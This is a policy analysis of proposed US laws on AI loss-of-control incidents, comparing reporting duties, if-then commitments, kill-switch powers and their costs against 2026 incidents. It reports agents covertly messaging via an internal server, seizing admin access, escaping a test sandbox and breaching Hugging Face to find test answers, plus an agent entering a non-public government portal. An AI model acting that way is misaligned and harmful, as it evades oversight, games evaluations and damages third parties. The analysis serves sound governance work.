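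A developer could game the clause by giving one agent internet access and another access to the weights, then letting the two exchange files. The clause should therefore treat agents that can pass messages or files to each other as one model. A developer could also shop for an assessor that hides copies in obvious places. The responsible office could reduce this risk by choosing the assessor and the date, without telling the developer in advance. The word "learns" creates another loophole, because a developer could avoid learning of escaped copies by not looking for them. The FRONTIER Act's wording for incident reports, based on facts that support a reasonable belief, would narrow this loophole, and the drills would expose a developer that had stopped looking.

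**Obsolescence.** The clause doesn't use a benchmark score, so a better model or a corrected test can't suddenly make it meaningless. But it relies on the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold to define a frontier model, and that threshold will become outdated. One hour is a guess, and it would be far too long if a model could copy itself across hundreds of servers in five minutes, so the Under Secretary should have the power to shorten the time but not to lengthen it. The clause also covers only copying, so it would miss a model that stayed on its own servers and persuaded an employee to help it. Congress would have to add a rule for that once researchers knew how to write a good one.

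### Objections to writing commitments into law

Karnofsky himself thought in 2024 that it was probably too early to require companies to follow specific if-then commitments. He imagined that regulation might be possible in "two or so years", which is now, but only if the practices had first been shown to work. Capability thresholds mostly haven't met that condition. Mengesha and colleagues found that developers' published thresholds still differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adds that oversight requires an overseer who can evaluate the system, which gets harder as the system's abilities outgrow the overseer's. He presents his findings as hypotheses because he rated only six cases, and did so alone.

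A law that fixed today's capability scores would lock in immature science. Congress could instead write into the statute the duties that don't depend on the science, such as drills, audits, notice of changes and the duty to stop, and let the regulator set and revise the scores. This gives less certainty, because a hostile regulator could set the scores badly, but a statute that contained only scores would be wrong within a year or two.

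Waiting for mature science also has a drawback. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical 2020 commitment to pause AI development if models appeared to deceive people or fake good behavior. Models have since done so, at least in tests, and development continued. This could mean that people change thresholds once they reach them, or that a threshold set in 2020 would have been too crude, since much of the deception appeared in artificial experiments. Either way, an early commitment would have forced someone to explain the decision to continue.

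A second objection is that these laws punish ambitious promises. In one example from Anthropic's change log, the company admitted in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days later than its policy allowed. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily fines, being three days late could cost up to $3 million, while a competitor that had promised to test once a year would owe nothing. Lawyers will therefore advise their clients to promise less.

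Companies may already be separating what they promise from what the law can enforce. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework for complying with it, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The pause pledge Anthropic dropped in February was in the voluntary policy, so dropping it may not have raised any question under California law.

A federal minimum is the best way to keep companies from promising too little, because they can't gain by going below it. Independent assessors also help, since they would give a thin framework a bad report. Amodei thinks companies also compete to look responsible, because good researchers choose employers partly for their safety practices. He says other companies notice when recruits tell them this. That may be true for hiring, but the pressure seems weaker when a promise would delay a product.

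People who think AI could escape human control consider any conditional rule too weak. In the discussion of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, one reader asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop when you get there". Representative Casar made a similar point about Amodei's essay and repeated his call for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A buffer before the threshold partly answers this objection, but only if tests can tell how far away the threshold is, which is doubtful for loss of control. The model clause would require the drills from the day a developer grants the access, however capable the model is, so it would at least not depend on that estimate.

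The last objection is that Congress can't bind a later Congress. After the 2008 crisis, for example, Congress imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion, though regulators kept some discretion below it. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, collapsed in March 2023. People still argue about how much the change contributed, but the bank was well over the old threshold. AI developers have at least as much money to spend on lobbying as banks do, and could seek a similar change.

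Still, raising the banking threshold took eight years, a public debate and votes in both houses, whereas Anthropic replaced its pause pledge by posting a document on its website. A statute also gives people outside the company a way to object. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opt in could sue a developer that ignored its framework, even if federal officials had lost interest in enforcing the law. Amodei wants a federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress took that approach, developers would still have to follow California's rule even if a later Congress repealed the federal one.

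## How the options would have handled the incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into computer systems that belonged to other organizations. Those incidents offer a practical test of the three options. To compare the options, it helps to put a number on readiness by adding up five delays, counted from the moment an AI system starts doing something its developer did not intend:

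1. **Detection:** until somebody realizes what is happening.
2. **Notification:** until the responsible office hears about it.
3. **Decision:** until an official concludes that the government should act.
4. **Lawful order:** until a valid order reaches a company that can stop the system.
5. **Compliance:** until the company has actually stopped it.

A smaller total means greater readiness. If one step can't happen, for instance because no law lets anyone issue an order, the total has no upper limit. The sum is crude because it overstates the time when steps overlap, as when a company starts shutting a model down before anyone orders it to, and because a fast order against the wrong model would score well. But it shows which delay a bill would shorten.

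### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The company had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability, and it ran the test in an environment that was supposed to have no direct route to the internet. In its August technical report, OpenAI reconstructed what happened:

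- **Around May 26.** Agents in other internal work had been leaving notes for each other on a software server inside the company. An internal team noticed this, and also noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- **June 27.** A security alarm went off. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
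- **July 5.** After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline and closed the gaps they knew about. Testing resumed on July 7.
- **July 8.** Agents began reaching the public internet through a different flaw.
- **July 11 to 13.** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they expected to find the test's answers.
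- **July 19 and 20.** Another alarm went off. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, told Hugging Face and began containing them.
- **July 23 to 29.** OpenAI reported all work on that family of models shut down by July 23, then found one more version still running and stopped it on July 29.

Hugging Face had noticed the attack first. It disclosed the attack on July 16 and told law enforcement, but did not know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

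Detection took 12 days, counting from July 8, and the public learned a day later, on July 21. No federal official had a clear power to order a shutdown, so there is no decision or order to time. Compliance took nine days, even though the company wanted the models off.

The May and June dates matter most for a reporting law, and the best-known outside review doesn't cover them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13. OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

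### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around the blocks on a website of statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and opened files that were not public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

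The Australian government didn't notice the breach. OpenAI had an internal record of it by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on papers tabled on November 23. OpenAI told the government on September 10. Detection took up to 55 days and notification another 29, for a total of up to 84.

OpenAI had sent the warning to a public mailbox, where an official read it on September 11. The agency that runs the portal told Australia's cyber security center on September 15, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI did not cause most of that delay, and a shorter legal deadline for developers would not have reduced that part.

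### Anthropic's breaches

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured security tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. If the first breach was in April, at least three months passed before the public heard about it.

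It's less clear that this was a loss of control. If a tester tells a model to attack a practice target and a setup error points it at a real company, the model may be doing exactly what the tester asked. The company suffers the same break-in, but the fault lies with the test.

All three incidents look like Deviations, the mildest degree on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, because the damage known so far is limited and the developers could contain it. As far as is known, none involved a model copying itself to servers its developer couldn't reach. They are therefore a good test of reporting duties but a weaker test of emergency orders.

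### Running the cases through the bills

The table assumes that each bill became law early enough for its rules to be finished before April 2026. It counts each reporting deadline from the latest date on which the developer could have learned of the incident: July 20 for Hugging Face, August 12 for Medicare and July 30 for Anthropic's breaches. The table leaves out H.R. 9363, the bill to write CAISI into law, because it would not require developers to report anything.

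| Case | Bill | Company covered? | Event reportable? | Latest date the office would have known | Could an order have issued? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Almost certainly; Commerce decides | Probably | July 27 | No such power |
| Hugging Face | FRONTIER Act | Yes | Probably | July 23 | Only on a finding of catastrophic risk, which was unlikely |
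| Hugging Face | AI Kill Switch Act | Probably, but perhaps not for the unreleased model | Doubtful, because it happened in a test | August 4, if reportable | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Medicare | H.R. 9477 | Almost certainly | Probably | August 19 | No such power |
| Medicare | FRONTIER Act | Yes | Unclear | August 15, if reportable | No |
| Medicare | AI Kill Switch Act | Probably | Doubtful, because the agent was pursuing its assigned goal | August 27, if reportable | Doubtful, and the breach was long over |
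| Anthropic | H.R. 9477 | Almost certainly | Probably | August 6 | No such power |
| Anthropic | FRONTIER Act | Yes | Unclear | August 2, if reportable | Very unlikely |
| Anthropic | AI Kill Switch Act | Probably, but perhaps not for the internal model | Doubtful, because it happened in tests | August 14, if reportable | Doubtful |

In the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents, the company told the public before any deadline would have passed. Only in the Medicare case would a deadline have forced disclosure sooner than it happened, by 14 to 26 days depending on the bill. That report would have gone to an official in Washington, and neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act requires anyone to warn the victim. The FRONTIER Act's limit on who may read reports could also make the official hesitate to tell the Australian government.

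California's SB 53 was already in force, but its clause on loss of control did not apply to any of these events because nobody died or was injured.

#### When should OpenAI's clock have started?

The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and OpenAI's responders knew much of what had happened on June 27. If those events counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have owed a report by June 30, 11 days before the breach of Hugging Face began. The discovery on July 5 would have made a report due on July 8, the day agents began getting out again. H.R. 9477 most clearly covers the June events because it includes failed attempts to get around safeguards, and it would have required a report by July 4.

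The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* takes the strict view that any model that breaks out of its testing environment has evaded its developer's control. OpenAI could argue that it never lost control in June, since its staff could have stopped the run and chose not to. A definition based on whether people can reliably stop a system would support this argument, but the argument is much weaker after July 7, when the agents got past the repairs within a day.

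Congress would have to choose between these readings or let an agency choose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the phrase "critical safety incident" could cause the same trouble as CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting hacks.

An early report might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI found the July 5 compromise itself and fixed the flaws it knew about, and the agents then used one it didn't know about. But at that point the people leading incident response did not understand that agents were passing messages to one another, although other staff had seen it. A legal duty to report would have made someone collect those facts in one document, which a lawyer and a senior manager would probably have read. That might have been enough to keep testing from resuming on July 7.

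An office that receives reports from both sides of an incident could also match them. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public file reports, so Hugging Face could have sent one on July 16. Hugging Face later told OpenAI that it had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. If it had found that address by July 16, an official could have called OpenAI the same day and saved about four days. The bill makes this less likely than it should be, because the Under Secretary must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

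### Gaps in the wording

The AI Kill Switch Act, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a loss of control as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. That definition misses much of what happened in 2026, because the trouble was often the methods agents used to pursue intended goals. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to solve the problems OpenAI had set them, and the agent in Australia was looking up medical spending.

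Adding "or pursues an intended goal by unauthorized means" would cover too much. OpenAI says most cheating by its models consists of finding answers on public websites or in a project's old versions, and that developers sometimes want clever shortcuts. A duty to report all of that would send the office more reports than it could handle. A narrower rule would require a report whenever a model enters a computer system without the owner's permission. A duty officer could apply it quickly, and computer-crime law already uses the concept of unauthorized access, although courts have disagreed about its limits. The rule would cover all three incidents, including Anthropic's misconfigured tests, regardless of who was at fault. It would not cover problems inside a developer's own network, such as the message board, so near-miss reporting would still have to cover those.

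**Structured testing.** OpenAI and Anthropic would probably cite the Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing as their first defense. The exclusion is easiest to defend for what happens inside a test. Once an agent is in somebody else's production system, the test's structure has failed. The bill's text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why it fits the incident so badly. The sponsors introduced it anyway, and Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) presents the bill as a response to that incident. Adding one sentence that ends the exclusion when a system affects anything outside the test environment would fix the problem.

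**Unreleased models.** The Kill Switch Act covers companies through the technology they offer to third parties. OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models in the incident as a research prototype that it never intended to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, so the bill might still cover OpenAI for part of the incident.

The $500 million revenue test also creates a problem for new products, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means a particular model, a model that went on sale in 2026 couldn't bring its developer under the act until 2027, because it earned nothing in 2025. By then the developer may have replaced it. The Homeland Security Secretary could correct this in the yearly update of the definitions.

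**The threshold for emergency orders.** The House text of the FRONTIER Act covers internal use, including use of the unreleased prototype. But the threshold for emergency orders is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and nothing in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach comes near it. A secretary could have argued that the test covers possible future harm, and that agents able to break into one well-defended company might also break into a hospital network. That argument would have been decent in late July but poor on June 30, when the only evidence was a strange message board.

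The high bar is defensible, because a secretary shouldn't shut down a model over every Deviation. But Congress could add an intermediate power, which would have been useful on June 30. The Under Secretary would only have to show that a model had gotten out of its test environment to order the developer to preserve its logs and admit government testers for a week.

**Publicity.** In *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin (R-Ind.) cited the OpenAI escape as the sort of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the bill would keep the incident report confidential. The public learned about the Hugging Face incident because both companies chose to disclose it.

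### What an if-then rule would have changed

Detection was the longest delay at Hugging Face and in Australia. A reporting deadline does little to shorten that delay. If-then rules can do more, because they can require a developer to monitor for incidents.

The automatic review system that OpenAI uses on its commercial products was not running during the test. OpenAI later ran it on a set of records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company also found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Those safeguards would have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to see what the models could do without them. Monitoring avoids this problem because a model can perform at full strength while another system monitors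 it.

That suggests a simple commitment: a developer that switches off a model's safeguards for a test must monitor that test at least as closely as it monitors its products. A second commitment, to cover July 7, would stop testing if agents take control of any system outside their assigned environment, until someone who doesn't run the tests confirms that the environment is secure. Neither commitment depends on a capability score. However, OpenAI did its check with hindsight, on records it already knew were bad, so the check doesn't establish how many false alarms the monitor would have raised in an ordinary week.

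The FRONTIER Act's version would have done less. It would have required OpenAI to follow the framework OpenAI wrote, with an outside assessor reporting at least every six months. The first sightings on May 26 came only 43 days before July 8, so the whole period could easily have fallen between two reports. OpenAI would also have submitted a summary of internal risks every three months, but the summary could hardly have included a danger that the company's own incident managers did not yet understand.

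The model clause proposed above, which would bar certain kinds of access until the developer passes a drill, would not have prevented the breach either. It limits what a developer lets an agent do, and OpenAI did not let these agents onto the internet. The drills might still have helped at the end, because a company that had practiced finding every running copy of a model would probably have found the last one before July 29.

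### Preparation beyond the legal text

Officials who receive a report still need people, phone numbers and practice. Mengesha and colleagues suggest working out these needs from many different scenarios instead of guessing which crisis is most likely. For each scenario, they ask three yes-or-no questions about a government capability:

- Does the scenario call for it?
- Could a competent government supply it in time without preparing?
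- Would the response fail without it?

The pilot found that governments could not be counted on to improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities it rated. Existing agencies could do some of the work in biological and cyber crises, but much less in a loss of control of AI.

The pilot's results also bear on the value of a monitoring office. Among capabilities that help without backfiring, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest. But mobilizing institutions changed the course of the crisis in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a system's deployment did so in 32 percent, the highest share. Coordination helps in nearly every scenario but rarely changes the course of a crisis by itself. These rankings are as rough as the pilot's other results.

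#### Hiring and clearances

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the many jobs the bill gives the Under Secretary. The bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions, and its registration fees cover only the cost of registration. Such an office would probably spend its first year writing rules. It would also need people who can read an agent's logs and judge whether an engineer's explanation makes sense. Some of them would need a top-secret clearance, which has often taken more than six months to get.

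#### Contacts

The FRONTIER Act would make large developers give the Under Secretary three named contacts, the first of whom must answer inquiries. Few useful provisions in the bills would be easier to carry out. But the requirement does not cover server companies or platforms like Hugging Face, and it does not give developers a contact in the government. OpenAI sent the Medicare warning to a public mailbox, apparently because it had no better address or didn't use the one it had. The responsible office should therefore publish a phone number that someone answers even at night, and keep a list of its counterparts in allied governments.

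Mengesha and colleagues recommend two steps that cost almost nothing: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking whether working relationships with laboratories, suppliers and foreign regulators exist. They cite research from the British think tank Chatham House, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, when they already needed them.

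#### Exercises

OpenAI's timeline would make a good first exercise. Officials would receive the May 26 observation, then the June 27 alarm, then the July 5 discovery, each as a two-paragraph report, without being told what came next. At each step they would write down whom they would call and what they would ask. The exercise would take a day and show whether anyone would have objected before testing resumed.

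The government should also rehearse other cases. A flu pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. Twelve of the 15 scenarios in an American national planning set concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. A set of AI scenarios should include one in which a model stays on its own servers and misleads its developer, and another in which the developer refuses to cooperate.

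Exercises also need somebody to act on the results. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services ran a flu pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion with state officials. The draft report, written a few months before COVID-19 arrived, found confusion about which federal agencies were responsible for what.

#### What a monitoring office alone would provide

| Preparation | Delay it shortens | Would a monitoring office alone provide it? |
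|---|---|---|
| A named lead body | Notification, decision | Yes, if the law makes it the lead in an emergency as well as the recipient of reports |
| Contacts at developers and server companies | Notification, compliance | Yes, though server companies would take part voluntarily |
| Contacts in allied governments | Notification | Yes, if the law lets it share reports abroad |
| Technical and cleared staff | Decision | Yes, if Congress pays for them before they are needed |
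| Power to obtain logs | Decision | Only with subpoena power |
| Exercises | Decision, lawful order, compliance | Partly; it could rehearse its advice, but there would be no order to practice |
| Authority to stop a model or clear it off rented servers | Lawful order | No |
| Checking that a model has really stopped | Compliance | Only with the developer's consent |
| Monitoring inside the developer | Detection | No, though reports of near misses would show who lacks it |

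OpenAI began stopping its agents at Hugging Face the same day it understood what they were doing, so an order to stop them would have saved little time. Mengesha and colleagues' warning that one missing capability could defeat the whole response is therefore too pessimistic for the incidents of 2026. The warning fits better where a developer disputes the danger, or where copies of the AI are running on servers the developer doesn't control. A monitoring office could then explain to the president what was happening, but it would need someone else's authority to stop it.

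## What each option costs, and when it is worth paying

A law that speeds up the government's response saves money only in a year when an AI system escapes control, but developers and taxpayers pay for it every year. The possible costs are paperwork and audits, public spending, delayed releases, investors' uncertainty, and the damage from a mistaken shutdown. Federal agencies have published cost estimates for reporting rules much like those in the bills, but nobody appears to have published an official or scholarly estimate of what delay, uncertainty or a mistaken shutdown would cost under these proposals.

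### Paperwork and audits

The closest precedent is a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI. Companies would have notified the department every quarter if they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquire a very large computing cluster. The department would then have sent questions about security, ownership of model weights and safety test results, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The government wanted test results on self-replication, among other dangers, so the rule would have produced some evidence about loss of control.

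In the Federal Register (2024), Commerce estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined and expected zero to 15 companies to qualify. If 15 did, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one person's work. The rule never took effect, so nobody has tested the estimate in practice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said its members thought the estimate too low, because a company would need answers from its lawyers and from the teams that run its computing clusters, build its models, test them and forecast demand. The Chamber treated 333 hours as the most any company would spend, but each company would spend more if fewer of them shared the same 5,000 hours. CCIA (2024), a technology trade group, said quarterly reports would also burden the agency that had to read them. It asked for one or two reports a year and 60 days to answer follow-up questions.

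The cost would be small even if the estimate were far off. When CISA estimated the cost of its own rule on reporting hacks, it valued lawyers' and managers' time at about $122 an hour. At that rate, 5,000 hours would cost the industry $610,000 a year. Ten times as many hours at $300 each would cost $15 million, or $1 million for each of 15 companies. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so $1 million would add about 0.3 percent to the yearly AI spending of the smallest company covered.

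Costs grow when a law covers many organizations. For example, CISA estimated that its proposed cyber incident reporting rule would cost about $2.6 billion over 11 years, according to Jaikaran (2024) in *CIRCIA*, a Congressional Research Service overview. Industry would pay $1.4 billion of that and the federal government $1.2 billion, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA proposes cyber incident reporting rules under CIRCIA to strengthen US cybersecurity*.

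The biggest cost to industry is reading the rule. In the Federal Register (2024), CISA assumed that each of 316,244 covered organizations would need 13 hours, worth $1,587, to learn its duties. Another 12.9 million organizations would each spend about 17 minutes, worth $34, finding out that the rule didn't apply to them. The total would be about $502 million for the covered organizations and $432 million for the others. Nearly a third of the cost to industry would fall on organizations that owe no reports.

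An AI law with a size test in the statute avoids most of this, because a company knows whether it has trained a model with 10^26 operations. H.R. 9477 leaves coverage to the Commerce Department, so more companies would need lawyers to find out whether they are covered. CISA's figures may still change, since its final rule was under White House review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

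No one has published a cost estimate for the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits and six-monthly assessments. They would probably cost far more than the reports, because assessors would need expensive specialists who can evaluate a frontier model.

Experience with financial auditing gives some reason to distrust early cost estimates. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission expected a new duty to assess financial controls to cost an average of about $91,000 a year per company, excluding the outside auditor's fee. A 2005 survey of 217 mostly large companies found an average first-year cost of more than $4 million, including that fee. If an AI assessment cost $10 million a year, five very large developers would pay $50 million a year in total, more than three times the pessimistic estimate for reports.

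### Public spending

H.R. 9363 would give CAISI $20 million a year. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act included $300 million over three years, an average of $100 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A monitoring office that also received incident reports might cost between $20 million and $100 million a year.

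CISA's rule would cost the government about $5,700 for each of the 210,525 reports CISA expected by 2033. An AI office would receive far fewer reports, but each would take longer to assess, and the office would have to pay its experts even in a year with no reports.

A standby power needs more staff than a monitoring office does. Lawyers have to draft and defend orders, engineers have to check that a shutdown worked, and everyone has to practice. No estimate of the cost exists for this option either. The break-even example below assumes $150 million a year, close to what the National Transportation Safety Board spends.

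### Delay to releases

Much of the argument over Executive Order 14409 was about delay. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reported that some companies wanted 14 days instead of the draft's 90, and that Trump thought the order "could've been a blocker". *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that when he signed the 30-day version, the White House said overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

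Suppose a new model adds $10 million a day to its developer's sales. A 14-day delay would cost the developer $140 million in sales, a 30-day delay $300 million and a 90-day delay $900 million. The developer would lose less if the review overlapped with its own testing, or if customers who had to wait still bought the model later. Customers would also lose the benefits of the better model during the delay.

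A duty to report incidents doesn't delay any release, and neither does a standby power until someone uses it. If-then commitments can delay one, because a developer that reaches a threshold without the required safeguard has to wait. Amodei has proposed a deliberate pause of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build the next one.

Developers already face delays without any of these laws. The limited preview that the White House requested for GPT-5.6 delayed the model's broad launch by at least 12 days, and the June export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. A law that replaced these improvised interventions with fixed rules might therefore reduce delay.

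### Investors' uncertainty

A power that nobody uses can still cost developers money if investors worry about it. If lenders charged an extra tenth of a percentage point on $100 billion of debt, borrowers would pay another $100 million a year. Share price movements when the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act were introduced in July are a poor measure of this effect, because few investors can have expected either bill to pass, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies.

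Oversight could also reassure investors, who might welcome the FRONTIER Act's fixed deadlines after June's open-ended export controls. The Kill Switch Act would reassure them less because its orders have no time limit.

### A mistaken shutdown

The June suspension is the closest real case, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of what it cost Anthropic or its customers. For a rough sense of scale, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

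CrowdStrike's customers had no warning and no substitute during its outage. A business that loses access to an AI model can often switch to an older version or a competitor's, though it may need weeks to test the replacement. Switching will get harder as companies hand more work to agents. The Kill Switch Act's plan for moving customers to a backup or earlier version would reduce the damage more than a faster appeal would, because much of the loss comes in the first days.

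### Whether light duties turn into licensing

Some opponents accept that a light duty imposes little burden now but worry about what it could become. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, reportedly made this argument in May 2026. Officials had thought he would accept the draft order, which ruled out mandatory licensing. The night before the planned signing, he began warning that the voluntary review could become mandatory in practice and that future administrations could abuse it, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. He called Trump the next morning, and Trump canceled the ceremony. The Washington Post also attributed the cancellation to calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but Musk and Meta denied this, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*.

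The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the change Sacks feared has already happened without a statute. In its view, the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The system developed over several steps. The June export controls showed developers what could happen if they refused a request, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. The think tank adds that because the framework is secret, an administration could name one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other.

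Commentators on the right have similar complaints. Stephen Pimentel, in Blaze Media's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), calls the order regulation "that will not say its name" and objects to its classified criteria. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told the Associated Press that the order was a step in the right direction, but that the NSA director's discretion set a "dangerous precedent".

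Ignoring a true licensing law is illegal, whereas OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 on schedule. The claim that OpenAI complied out of fear is a reasonable inference. The timing also weakens Sacks's case against the voluntary review. The government imposed the June export controls under an older law, before the review framework existed, so permanently canceling the order would not have prevented them.

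The Center for American Progress draws a different lesson than Sacks does. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. In September, Sacks was still arguing that safety is up to developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

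To run a licensing system, a government must see a model before release and be able to hold it back. An incident-reporting duty allows neither. Prerelease review lets officials see the model, and a standby power lets them hold it back, so an administration with both powers and no time limits would have most of a licensing system. Time limits and written standards therefore matter more if Congress combines the options.

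Light duties can grow, as when CISA proposed to cover more than 300,000 organizations, but they can also shrink or stall. Congress relaxed its bank supervision threshold in 2018, and a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body for AI companies stalled inside the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

We can roughly estimate the cost of the risk that a monitoring office leads to licensing. Suppose licensing would delay one release a year by 90 days at each of five developers, and each delay would cost $900 million. Licensing would then cost $4.5 billion a year, and each percentage point the office added to the chance of licensing would have an expected cost of $45 million a year. An office worth $110 million a year, as in the example below, would stop being worthwhile if it raised that chance by about 2.4 points.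 This estimate ignores any benefit from licensing, and an office might also lower the chance by giving Congress a milder response to the next incident.

### One federal rule or many state ones

Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act present it partly as a way to save developers money. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters (D-Calif.) contrasts uniform safety standards with a "fifty-state patchwork".

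Overriding state rules on incident reports alone would probably save little. If each state's rule cost the industry $610,000 a year, the same as Commerce's 2024 estimate, the rules in California, New York and Illinois would together cost $1.8 million a year, and rules in all 50 states about $30 million. Congress could also reduce duplication without overriding state rules. CISA's proposal, for example, would excuse an organization from reporting to CISA if it already sends a similar report to another federal agency and the two agencies have an agreement.

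A single federal rule is more useful when state requirements conflict. For example, one state might require a developer to delete user logs after 90 days to protect privacy, while another requires it to keep them for two years. But the three state laws on frontier AI are largely alike, so a federal override would mainly protect developers from possible future conflicts.

The dispute is over whether the federal rule should be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but let states regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks, and would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in all three states. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the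 advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that the bill turns the current floor into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the override.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two software industry groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO and consumer groups criticized its override of state AI laws. Earlier attempts to override those laws failed. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, and that a later attempt through the annual defense bill also failed.

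Ted Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, would reject a federal ceiling. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure with a federal floor. Trahan's November outline also moved to a floor, which makes the bill easier for Democrats to support but gives industry much less of what it wanted.

For loss of control, Congress could set one federal form and deadline for incident reports and let states exceed the federal minimum on everything else.

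### A break-even example

The following numbers are illustrative. As in the false-alarm table above, I assume a 2 percent chance of a real need each year, an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and false alarms in 5 percent of the years without one.

Suppose a standby power would end an emergency 60 days sooner, and each day does $500 million of damage. A mistaken shutdown lasts 30 days and costs $5 billion. Each year the power then brings:

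- a benefit of 2% × 80% × 60 days × $500 million = $480 million;
- a cost from mistaken shutdowns of 98% × 5% × $5 billion = $245 million;
- an upkeep cost of $150 million.

The shutdown power has a net value of $85 million a year. If the false alarm rate doubles to 10 percent, mistaken shutdowns cost $490 million a year and the power has a net cost of $160 million a year.

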